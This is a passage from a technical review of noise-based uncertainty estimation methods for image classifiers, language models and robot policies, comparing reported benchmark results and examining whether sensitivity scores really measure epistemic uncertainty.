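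The new class weights raised ExGrad's average AUROC from 0.883 to 0.895, the layer weights raised it to 0.906, and the smoothing raised it to 0.911. The layer weights helped most on CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where they added six points.

Two of the baselines need correcting. Wang and Ji report AUROCs of 0.11 to 0.28 for GradNorm because they treat large gradients as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, whereas the original method uses small gradients. With the sign reversed, GradNorm averages 0.814, about the same as entropy, and its 0.893 on CIFAR-100 against house numbers is better than REGrad's result. NEGrad is the length of the average gradient when the label is drawn from the network's own probabilities. That average is exactly zero for every input, so the published NEGrad scores can only reflect rounding errors or some detail of the code.

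Wang and Ji also ran two tests that don't involve foreign images. In the first, they sorted the predictions from most to least certain and checked whether the errors came last, using a measure called rAULC, where higher is better. The second was active learning, for which the table gives the accuracy averaged over ten rounds of labelling and four datasets. The last column gives the time needed to score 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

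| Score | Error ranking, all four datasets | Error ranking, CIFAR-100 | Active learning accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.902 | 0.863 | 46.0% | 3.1 |
| Input noise | 0.869 | 0.772 | 46.5% | 32.6 |
| Weight noise | 0.863 | 0.705 | 47.5% | 43.2 |
| Inserted dropout | 0.874 | 0.783 | 47.7% | 16.2 |
| ExGrad | 0.897 | 0.841 | 47.1% | 34.7 |
| Laplace | 0.874 | 0.792 | 44.1% | 22.6 |
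| REGrad | 0.904 | 0.858 | 48.8% | 75.9 |

REGrad and entropy are practically tied on error ranking, although REGrad takes 25 times as long. In active learning, REGrad leads the best competing score by 0.2 percentage points or less on three of the datasets. On handwritten digits it leads by 2.5 points, but its results there varied by about 3.5 points between runs. The comparison doesn't include random selection, so it can't show whether any of the scores is worth using to choose examples.

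The noise also needs tuning, which takes some data. The best size for the weight noise was 0.008 for three of the networks but about 27 times smaller, 0.0003, for the CIFAR-100 network. REGrad's λ also varied, from 0.2 to 0.4. Small changes around the chosen values hardly affected REGrad's results, but someone with only a trained network wouldn't know which values to try first.

### Input steps in a chosen direction

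Random pixel noise mostly moves the input in directions that have little effect on the network's output. *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation* (Alarab and Prakoonwit, 2021) instead uses the fast gradient sign method, which attackers use to make a network misclassify an image. Its method, MC-AA, gives every test input the same arbitrary label and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It then adds ε times the sign of the gradient to the input, for about 20 evenly spaced values of ε between −ε_max and ε_max. The score is the mutual information of the outputs, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when the network confidently predicts different classes at different values of ε.

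In a linear classifier, a step of size ε changes the logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whatever the input, so MC-AA's score depends only on how close the input is to the class boundary. Alarab and Prakoonwit designed MC-AA this way to flag points where the classes overlap, including mislabelled ones, and they call the noise at these points aleatoric and irreducible.

MC-AA was tested on error prediction, where an input's distance from the decision boundary is useful. Its AUROC was 0.88 for fraudulent Ethereum accounts and 0.80 for illicit Bitcoin transactions, where three other methods reached at most 0.75. The best ε_max was 0.1 for Bitcoin and 0.00081 for Ethereum, so this method also needs labelled data for tuning. On Wang and Ji's eight detection pairs, MC-AA averaged only 0.735.

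Alarab and Prakoonwit link their method to Bayesian weight uncertainty through the condition δx/x = δw/w, meaning that the input and the weights change by the same proportion. They argue that this holds when ε is very small, but shrinking both changes doesn't make the two ratios equal. A step of the same size in every feature also changes small features by a larger proportion than large ones.

ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, takes an input step for the opposite reason. It divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class. The score is the highest probability after the step. To first order,

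log S(after) ≈ log S(before) + ε ‖∇_x log S‖₁

where S is the highest probability. The step therefore rewards images with large input gradients, and ODIN treats a high result as a sign of a familiar image.

This works because familiar images tend to have larger input gradients than most foreign ones, as Liang and colleagues found on a CIFAR-10 network. The difference remained when they compared images with the same highest probability. If sensitivity to the input indicated ignorance, we would expect the foreign images to have the larger gradients.

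The temperature helps explain the difference from input noise. With two classes and T = 1, the gradient of log S is (1 − S) times the gradient of the gap between the logits. For confident predictions, 1 − S is nearly zero, which makes familiar images look stable. At T = 1,000, all the probabilities are almost equal, so 1 − S is about one half for every image, and differences between images come mainly from how steeply the logit gap rises. A trained network responds strongly to the features it has learned, and a foreign image may contain few of them, so its logit gap may rise less steeply.

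ODIN worked well on images far from the training distribution. For a CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 4.3% of small crops of ImageNet pictures, compared with 34.7% for plain confidence. When Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20, ODIN raised the AUROC only from 0.766 to 0.778.

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), temperature scaling generally improves the separation more than the input step does. Liang and colleagues chose the step size separately for each foreign collection, using 1,000 of its images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the procedure so that choosing the step size no longer requires foreign images.

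### Steep functions and nearby boundaries

The standing objection to all input-based scores is that they also measure the slope of the target function. Suppose y = x between 0 and 1 and y = 100x − 99 between 1 and 2, and a network has learned both parts perfectly from unlimited data. Input noise with σ = 0.01 gives the output a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first part and 1 in the second, although the network has nothing left to learn in either. If its output is constant above 2, the score there is zero, even though it had no training examples in that region.

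More data doesn't remove the problem. As a network learns the true function, its variance under input noise approaches σ² times the squared slope of that function, while its epistemic variance approaches zero. In classification, the slope is usually steepest at the boundary between classes, so an input near the boundary gets a high score even when the data determine exactly where the boundary is.

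In line with this objection, *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that, for a few architectures, the average sensitivity to input noise was practically the same on training and test images. This suggests that the score is a poor indicator of whether the network has already been fitted to a particular image. The training and test images come from the same source, so sensitivity could still differ on images from other sources.

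Using input noise to estimate uncertainty requires assuming that the true function is about equally steep everywhere, or correcting for its slope. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* uses a weaker requirement, that the disturbance be tolerable for the task. For example, if a photograph is rotated by 90 degrees before being enlarged, the correct result rotates with it, so any other change is an error.

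A comparison in *CUPID* supports this choice. On three sets of natural photographs, variation under rotation had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.49 with the actual errors of a network that enlarges images, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for variation under Gaussian pixel noise.

### Learning the disturbance from data

The method that gives *CUPID* its name also looks for changes that should leave the output alone, but it learns them. Its theoretical appendix considers the largest change to an input that keeps the output within a small tolerance. The method itself works on hidden features. A small added network takes the features m at one layer and produces altered features m′, and training minimises

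‖change in output‖₁ − λ₁ ‖m′ − m‖₁

over the training examples. The added network thus learns to alter familiar features as much as possible without affecting the prediction. On a test input, the epistemic score is how much the prediction changes after all. If the features are unlike those in training, the learned alteration may no longer be harmless.

The appendix, which builds on Wang and Ji's propositions, doesn't justify the score. It shows that an input change that leaves the output fixed corresponds to a weight change that does the same, but epistemic uncertainty concerns weight changes that do affect the prediction. In the linear model, any step perpendicular to w leaves the output fixed, so the largest such step is infinite at every input, familiar or not. The appendix also describes the size of this step inconsistently, first as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty and later as a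 sign of confidence.

The experiments are more favourable. For a network trained to detect glaucoma in retinal photographs, the epistemic score identified images from two other glaucoma collections with AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.978, compared with 0.733 and 0.941 for the best competing methods. On CIFAR-10 images, which do not resemble retinas, it scored 0.898, while a competing method scored 0.978. For error prediction, it was the best method on skin lesions, at 0.855, but on glaucoma it scored 0.769, well below the 0.829 of a Bayesian neural network.

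It is less clear that the search for large harmless changes produces these results. Without the term that rewards large changes, the AUROCs on the three foreign collections were 0.839, 0.977 and 0.875, which differ from the results with the term by about as much as results vary between runs. Doubling λ₁ from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures to 0.528. Most of the signal seems to come from training the added network to preserve predictions on familiar features, so the method still needs the training data that random noise was meant to replace.

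Other recent methods use data more directly. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) randomly changes one layer's weights, then adjusts the next layer to keep the outputs on a calibration set nearly the same. Several networks made this way form an ensemble, and they can differ only where the calibration data don't determine the answer. This method keeps the convenience of random noise but again requires the changes to preserve the fit.

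In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) store hidden activations from the training set. They then give each activation of a test input a variance based on the nearest stored activations. The network's predictions stay the same, and one pass gives the uncertainty without sampling or gradients.

*TULiP* (2025) accounts for the training process without repeating it. It derives a bound on how far the final prediction could have moved if a small change had been made to the network's function shortly before the end of training. The remaining training can correct this hypothetical change wherever there are data, whereas fixed noise added to a finished network is not corrected.

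## What does noise inside language models and robot policies reveal?

Random noise is most attractive for large generative models, because the alternatives are hard to carry out. A deep ensemble requires training a model with billions of weights several times. Developers often keep the training data secret, which rules out methods that depend on it. An older shortcut is to leave dropout on at test time, but many popular language models, including the Llama family, are trained without dropout.

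A language model's text varies even without added noise, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by drawing from its predicted probabilities. A temperature setting controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. A standard way to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, is to ask the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. However, all ten answers come from the same weights, so they show how widely one model spreads its probability, but not whether a different model that fits the data equally well would answer differently. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) try to supply the missing variation by adding noise inside the model while it writes.

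### Uniform noise on the activations

For each answer, the method draws a new vector of random numbers, each uniform between 0 and a maximum α. At every token of the answer, it adds this same vector to the activations of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, in roughly the top third of the layers. The model still samples its tokens at a temperature of 0.5, so answers vary because of both the added noise and the sampling.

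Adding the same vector at every token is nearly equivalent to changing a layer's bias terms, the constants it adds regardless of input. Each vector therefore defines a slightly different model. The network can generate ten answers with ten different vectors in one batch, whereas ten sets of perturbed weights would need ten separate passes.

Liu and colleagues argue that noise on the biases has much the same effect as noise on the weights. If a unit has inputs h_j and the same number ε is added to each of its weights, its total input rises by ε Σh_j. If Σh_j is about the same for every network input, this is equivalent to changing the bias. But assuming a constant sum removes part of what makes weight noise depend on the network input, and independent noise on each weight would behave differently. In a final layer, independent weight noise with standard deviation σ gives each logit a variance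 of σ²‖h‖², whereas bias noise gives it a variance of σ² for every network input.

The layers share one noise vector because skip connections add each layer's output to a running total, where independent vectors would partly cancel. With 12 layers, the spread of the summed noise is 12 times that of one vector if the layers share it and about 3.5 times if they don't. On a set of school mathematics problems, one Llama model's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.827 with shared noise, 0.802 with independent noise and 0.765 with none. Both kinds of noise used the same α, so shared noise may have done better partly because it was stronger.

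The score is the entropy of the final answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the ten samples that give a particular answer, however they reach it. It is 0 if all ten agree, 0.61 for a seven-three split and 2.30 if all ten differ. A question counts as a hallucination if the most common answer is wrong.

The main case study tested Llama-2-7B-chat on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761 and left accuracy practically unchanged, at 24.1% compared with 23.6%. At temperature zero, noise alone also produced more varied answers to the questions the model got wrong.

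The entropy from noise alone correlated at 0.58 with the entropy from temperature alone, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that noise and temperature are complementary. This is hard to judge without knowing the correlation between two runs at the same temperature, which would also be below 1 because ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy.

The table gives the AUROC without and with noise on GSM8K, on CSQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions) and on TriviaQA (factual questions).

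| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

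The average gain is 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that small differences accumulate over many steps when the model reasons before answering, as it does on GSM8K and CSQA. Trivia answers are short, so differences have fewer steps in which to accumulate. The small gain on TriviaQA makes the results harder to interpret as evidence of epistemic uncertainty, because trivia questions depend most directly on what a model knows.

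These gains somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because Liu and colleagues used validation questions to tune α for each model and dataset but kept the temperature at 0.5. When they used one relative noise level for all three datasets, the gain for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K fell from 6.2 points to 3.4. Temperature can't entirely replace the noise, though. On GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise brought no further improvement, while adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 did.

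How disagreement is measured can matter more than the noise. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, a score based on token probabilities reached 0.793 without noise, well above the 0.751 that answer entropy reached with noise. Adding noise raised the probability-based score only to 0.799.

The gains may not carry over to newer models. Llama-2-7B-chat dates from 2023, and the newest of the six models from 2024. A model that solves fewer than a quarter of these problems makes many errors that a score can detect. Models from 2026 solve nearly all of them, and may repeat their few remaining errors confidently under noise.

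### Long answers and weight noise

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the weights that control attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones. The unperturbed model writes an answer, and noisy copies of the model then predict each token in it. Each token's epistemic score is the mutual information between the predicted token and the choice of copy, and the answer's score is the sum of its token scores.

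On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this score detected wrong answers from Llama-3.2-1B with an AUROC of 0.797, while the best competing method scored 0.718. But a sum over tokens grows with the length of the answer, and wrong answers tend to be long. Zhang and colleagues tested this themselves:

| Score on MATH500 | Summed over tokens | Averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise, mutual information | 0.797 | 0.616 |
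| Log-likelihood, no noise | 0.794 | 0.554 |
| Answer length alone | 0.763 | – |

The main comparison sums the noise score over tokens but averages log-likelihood. When both are summed, the noise score's advantage almost disappears. It is about 1.5 points on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, and on GSM8K with the smaller model the noise score does worse than log-likelihood, at 0.718 compared with 0.737. When both are averaged, the noise score leads by six points, so noise does seem to add some information per token, but neither average is a strong detector.

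Choosing among several answers to the same question is a better test of a score in one respect, because the score can't do well just by detecting which questions are hard. Zhang and colleagues generated 64 answers per MATH500 problem, kept the top tenth by each score and took a majority vote. The noise score gave an accuracy of 35.4% with the small model and 60.9% with the large one, compared with 33.3% and 59.4% for log-likelihood. This comparison doesn't include a method that keeps the shortest answers.

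The epistemic score did badly on FactScore, a test of factual accuracy that breaks generated text into single claims and checks each one. Keeping only the half of the texts with the lowest epistemic scores reduced the share of correct claims from 52.4% to 45.3%. If weight noise revealed gaps in a model's factual knowledge, that share should have risen.

### Setting the noise level with data

Some methods use a little data to decide how much noise to add. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add noise to one of the two thin matrices in a fine-tuned LoRA adapter. They scale the noise so that it changes the full weight matrix equally in every direction the adapter can reach. They then search for the largest noise size σ that keeps the loss on 500 training examples within a tolerance, usually 0.3% of its original value.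 The search took at most five rounds and needed no gradients.

Unlike the Laplace methods for adapters, this method fits only a single number to the data. For small noise, the expected rise in the loss is ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian over the adapter's directions, so the search in effect measures that trace. The directions of highest curvature dominate the trace and limit the noise in all the others, including flat ones where far more noise would raise the loss only a little. In the two-weight model, the familiar input (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input (0, 1) still get the same score, as they do under any isotropic noise.

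More data of the same kind doesn't reduce the noise either, because the loss is an average over examples and the tolerance is a fixed percentage of that average.

Shi and colleagues prove that their search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in σ near zero and that the prior is wide enough. Under these assumptions, some tolerance gives the same answer for every strength of the prior's influence, but the proof doesn't show that 0.3% is the right tolerance. It also compares only distributions of this one shape, so it can't show that the shape resembles the posterior's.

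The method improved calibration. For an ordinary adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.4 to 11.6 percentage points on one set of science questions and from 7.0 to 5.1 on an easier set. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on elementary science and tested it on college chemistry, the gap fell from 32.5 to 14.6 points.

Adding noise lowered the negative log-likelihood from 1.91 to 1.39 on chemistry and from 2.25 to 1.49 on physics. Guessing uniformly among four options scores 1.39, so the noisy model only matched uniform guessing on chemistry and did worse on physics. Laplace-LoRA scored 1.27 on chemistry and 1.28 on physics. Noise usefully made an overconfident model less confident, but temperature scaling can do that too.

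### Robots that fail

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Many recent ones output continuous movements instead of tokens, so they have no token probabilities to inspect. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* mainly studies π0.5, which gradually turns random numbers into a short sequence of actions. Drawing new random numbers produces different actions from the same weights, much as temperature does for a language model.

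The paper's method, PFD, holds the starting numbers fixed and changes the weights. To each chosen weight matrix it adds

ΔW = (σ / √d) A Bᵀ

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, and A and B are random matrices with 64 columns each. This low-rank form needs far fewer random numbers than noise on every weight. PFD compares five variants, the original model and four noisy copies, and each copy keeps its noise for a whole attempt at the task. The score is the variance of the proposed actions, averaged over the latest five predictions. Only the original model moves the robot.

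The simulated test covered 6,000 attempts at household tasks in 12 settings, with moved objects, changed scenes or altered object appearance. The table gives AUROCs for separating failed attempts from successful ones. "Sampling" is the variance of actions across different starting numbers. ACE uses the same samples but measures the entropy of the gripper's planned positions. RND uses a small added network, trained on successful attempts, to detect unfamiliar internal representations.

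| Setting | PFD | Sampling | ACE | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tasks, moved objects | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.604 |
| Spatial tasks, moved objects | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.815 |
| Spatial tasks, changed scene | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.888 | 0.927 |
| Long tasks, changed scene | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.921 | 0.747 |
| Goal tasks, altered appearance | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.951 | 0.732 |
| Average of all 12 settings | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
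| Real robot, new cup | 0.862 | 0.803 | 0.716 | 0.948 |

PFD did better than sampling in all 12 settings, which is good evidence that changing the weights reveals something that changing the starting numbers doesn't. Its advantage ranges from one or two points in some settings to 16 on object tasks with moved objects. Even there, its AUROC of 0.640 is poor, and RND nearly matches it.

PFD compares less favourably with ACE, which never changes the weights yet beats PFD in six of the 12 settings. Excluding object tasks with moved objects, where ACE fell below chance, PFD averages 0.886 and ACE 0.880. As with the language models, measuring disagreement better can help about as much as adding a new source of it.

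For the real-robot test, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box, then switched to a black cup. PFD came second to RND. With only 20 failures and 30 successes, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so PFD's lead over sampling could be due to chance. RND's larger lead over PFD is also uncertain.

PFD's performance depended heavily on noise strength. On 30 attempts with the green cup, the AUROC was 0.720 at σ = 0.05, 0.750 at 0.10, 0.655 at 0.20 and 0.400 at 0.30. In simulation, the best value for π0.5 was 0.6, six times the value chosen for the real robot. Another robot model did best at 0.05. PFD needs no training, but choosing its noise strength required attempts with known outcomes, including failures. RND and ACE need only successful attempts, which RND uses for training and ACE uses to divide space into cells.

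### Plausible models or a test of robustness?

In the Bayesian interpretation of these methods, each noisy copy is a model that the training data could have produced. Liu and colleagues expect this to hold because a model trained on so much data should have a narrow posterior close to the trained weights. A competing interpretation is that noise measures robustness, meaning how large a disturbance an answer survives. The two often agree because an answer that the data firmly determine tends to have a wide margin over the alternatives, but a confident guess can also have a wide margin.

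Under the Gaussian posterior, a plausible copy raises the total training loss by ½ tr(HH⁻¹) on average, which is half the number of quantities that vary. Liu and colleagues' shared vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B, so a plausible copy should raise the total loss by about 2,048 on average. The model was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the rise is about a billionth per token. Noise that changes the final answers to arithmetic problems almost certainly raises the loss by far more. Benchmark accuracy is too coarse to detect a rise as small as a billionth per token. One could object that tokens are not independent evidence and that a realistic posterior is wider, but the theory would then no longer supply its width.

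The tuning also fits badly with the Bayesian reading, because a trained model has one posterior whatever questions people ask it. The best α for Mistral-7B was 0.03 on GSM8K, 0.07 on CSQA and 0.01 on TriviaQA. This sevenfold range makes sense if the right amount of noise depends on how sensitive the task is to it.

Zhang and colleagues draw new noise at every token, although a single model would write the whole answer with the same weights. They present this as a modelling assumption, and found that it selected better answers on MATH500 than keeping one draw per answer. PFD keeps each draw fixed, as do Liu and colleagues, which is closer to the idea of sampling models. The better results from redrawing the noise at every token are easier to explain if the noise tests the stability of each reasoning step than if it samples models.

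Varying the prompt can give similar results to adding noise inside the model. Liu and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the AUROC on CSQA from 0.707 to 0.721 and on TriviaQA from 0.774 to 0.783, nearly as much as noise did. On GSM8K, shuffling didn't help, while noise added six points, so noise can't be merely a substitute for varying the prompt.

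Unstable answers often reflect a problem that is hard for models in general, even when the tested model knows how to solve it. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics problems in seven ways that preserve their meaning and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. They compared this with the share of other models that got the original problem wrong. The rank correlations were 0.56 and 0.53 on two collections of problems, and 0.55 and 0.42 among the problems that the tested model had solved.

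Their experiment changes the model's input, but Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they added noise to the weights. The scores they computed for one model rose with the number of times a different model had failed the question. The AUROC also tended to be lower on harder questions, so part of the score's overall success comes from separating easy questions from hard ones. In Bao and colleagues' data, solution length also tracks difficulty, which fits with its success as a detector. Difficulty can still reflect ignorance, since models trained on similar text may lack the same knowledge.

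More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, so a more direct test would be to fine-tune the policy on demonstrations with black cups. PFD's score for the black cup should then fall if it reflects missing data, but stay high however many demonstrations are added if it mainly reflects delicate movements. Another check would be whether the noisy copies disagree in the same situations as separately fine-tuned policies do.

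### States the model never met

Noise may also disturb a network in a way that no alternative model would. During training, later layers adapt to the outputs of earlier ones. Noise changes some layers but not others, so the later layers receive activations unlike those they processed in training. Disagreement can then come from their erratic response to these activations rather than from gaps in the data. *Perturb and Correct* avoids much of this problem by adjusting the next layer after each change.

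*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such states are recognisably unusual. The researchers showed eight open models two sentences, disturbed the activations on one of the sentences and asked which one it was. All eight models reached an accuracy of around 80% or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. The eight included 2026 models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B. According to the models' technical reports, none was trained with dropout or Gaussian noise.

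The models could often detect noise too weak to affect simple tasks. Qwen3.8-27B began to locate Gaussian noise when its standard deviation was just above 0.009, but still answered at least 95% of easy comprehension questions correctly at 0.04. Good answers therefore don't guarantee that a noisy network is in a familiar state. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of Liu and colleagues' method, which adds one constant vector throughout an answer. Fornasiere and colleagues added fresh noise at each token of one sentence and none to the rest of the prompt, so the contrast may have made the noise easier to notice.

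Strong noise damages the uncertainty estimates. Zhang and colleagues saw uncertainty rise sharply once their noise exceeded about 0.2, and concluded that the weights had moved too far from their trained values to give reliable estimates. On the real robot, PFD's score did worse than guessing at σ = 0.30.

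## Do sensitivity scores separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty?

Fine-tuning a robot on more demonstrations would show whether its score reflects missing data, and any sensitivity score can be tested the same way. An epistemic score should fall as the training set grows and, once examples are plentiful, stay low however noisy their labels are. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, explains why. Someone who knew the exact probability of every label would have no epistemic uncertainty, even about an input with several likely labels.

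### Noise in regression

Label noise is aleatoric, but a sensitivity score can legitimately depend on it when the sample size is fixed, because noise slows learning. In the two-weight model with 100 examples at (1, 0), raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 raises the Laplace variance there from 0.01 to 0.04, since each example adds only a quarter as much curvature. More data reverses this increase. With the noise variance still at 4, the Laplace variance returns to 0.01 with 400 examples and falls to 0.0001 with 40,000, so noise does not stop the score from approaching zero.

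Isotropic noise on the weights fails the first half of the test, because its score stays the same however many examples there are.

*Position* cites a stronger objection from Gruber and colleagues, who argue that even a linear model's total uncertainty is not the sum of noise and estimation error. Their argument concerns the width of a prediction interval, which scales with the standard deviation. With a noise variance of 4 and 100 examples, the estimation variance is 0.04, and the two variances add up to the total of 4.04. The corresponding standard deviations are 2 and 0.2, which sum to 2.2, but the total standard deviation is 2.01. Whether the parts add up therefore depends on whether uncertainty is measured as a variance or a standard deviation, which is a fairly mild problem.

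A harder problem is that the model has to learn the noise level from the same data, so it has no basis for estimating the noise where data are missing. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that aleatoric estimates from this kind of method are unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs.

### Mutual information

A regression network can output a noise variance alongside its prediction, but a classifier outputs only probabilities, which reflect both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The standard way to separate the two uses several plausible networks, such as draws from a Laplace posterior or the members of an ensemble. It treats the entropy of their average prediction as the total uncertainty, the average of their separate entropies as the aleatoric part, and the difference, known as the mutual information, as the epistemic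 part.

If two networks both give a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If one is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the total is still 0.69, but all of it is mutual information.

For small disturbances, a short formula connects this measure with sensitivity. Take two classes and let z be the gap between their logits. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so Var(p) ≈ p²(1 − p)² Var(z). The entropy curve has the second derivative −1/(p(1 − p)), so averaging before taking the entropy adds about ½ Var(p)/(p(1 − p)). Together these give

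mutual information ≈ ½ p(1 − p) Var(z)

The factor p(1 − p) is the same output spread that appears in the last-layer score ‖h‖² Σp_k(1 − p_k), and it can make mutual information rank two inputs in the opposite order from logit variance. Suppose a classifier is trained on 100 labels for an ambiguous input, half of them "yes". Then p is 0.5, Var(z) is about 0.04 and the mutual information is about 0.005. Suppose the classifier also extrapolates to p = 0.99 with Var(z) = 0.4 on an input far beyond the training data. The logit variance there is ten times as large, but the mutual information is only about 0.002.

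As z varies by two standard deviations in either direction, the ambiguous input's probability ranges from 0.40 to 0.60, but the second input's ranges only from 0.97 to 0.997. The plausible networks therefore disagree less about the second input's label, and mutual information correctly reflects this. It would still give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know where the training data are thin.

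### Logits or probabilities?

The variance of the logits also depends on label noise, although the example seems to favour it as a score because it ranks the two inputs the other way round. In the simplest classifier, each input has its own logit z, learned only from n labels of that input. The posterior variance of z is then about 1/(n p(1 − p)), which is larger when p is near 0 or 1 because consistent labels only weakly constrain how extreme the logit is. The table compares the possible scores in this model.

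| Labels seen | p | Variance of logit | Variance of probability | Mutual information | Mutual information under fixed logit noise (variance 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.0018 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.000025 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.000009 | 0.00005 | 0.0018 |

At equal sample sizes, logit variance is higher for the cleaner labels and probability variance is higher for the noisier ones. These effects cancel in the mutual information, leaving 1/(2n), which depends only on the number of labels. The formula therefore passes both halves of the test in this model when the posterior is accurate. It fails both with fixed noise, because its value never falls as data accumulate and is always higher where the labels are noisier.

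One popular method that works on logits does much worse than this comparison suggests. It trains a network to output a mean and a variance for each logit, and takes the variance of the means across plausible networks as the epistemic variance. To get a single number, it draws logits with that variance, applies the softmax, averages the probabilities and computes their entropy. But the entropy also depends on the mean logits. For the ambiguous input above, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes, and it would still be 0.69 if the epistemic variance were zero. For the extrapolated input, the entropy is about 0.07.

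Experiments in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) support this. They compared the logit method with mutual information, using four ways of sampling networks and four datasets. A single error measure, which combined the failures to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, was lower for mutual information in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The paper states that mutual information was better in all conditions, but the logit method had the lower error, 0.64 against 0.81, on a brain-signal dataset when networks were sampled by randomly deleting connections.

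### Nineteen methods on two datasets

Real networks show far less cancellation than the table. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and tested them all on CIFAR-10. It also tested all but one on ImageNet, where the remaining method ran into memory and stability problems. Twelve of the methods, including a last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG, dropout and deep ensembles, give a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split.

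For each of the twelve, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric parts across the test images. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Deep ensembles showed the same problem, so it isn't limited to methods that perturb a single network.

Each part also performed well on a task meant for the other. On ImageNet, the aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting artificially corrupted photographs, and the epistemic part predicted disagreement among human annotators notably well. A second decomposition, based on Bregman divergences, gave similarly high correlations. Corrupting the images should add epistemic uncertainty, but it hardly lowered the correlations.

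The approximation for mutual information may explain this. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks 2,500-fold, from 0.25 to 0.0001, as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9999. Unless Var(z) grows by a similar factor, p(1 − p) determines both the epistemic ranking and the ranking by entropy. Var(z) does grow that much under an accurate posterior in the one-logit-per-input model. It mostly can't under the Laplace approximation in this benchmark, because Kronecker factoring averages p(1 − p) over the whole training set and so discards the value at each input.

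Aleatoric and epistemic estimates would correlate somewhat even if both were perfect. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network's epistemic uncertainty should be higher on the ambiguous ones. To measure this unavoidable correlation, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of labels from several annotators and correlated that with each method's epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attribute anything above 0.78 to the formulas.

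The 0.45 is not an upper bound on the correlation between the true quantities, because annotator labels are a rough measure of ambiguity and contain many ties. On ImageNet, nearly all the methods' best estimates correlate with these labels at only 0.37 to 0.46, so an epistemic score that simply copied the aleatoric one would also correlate with them at around 0.4.

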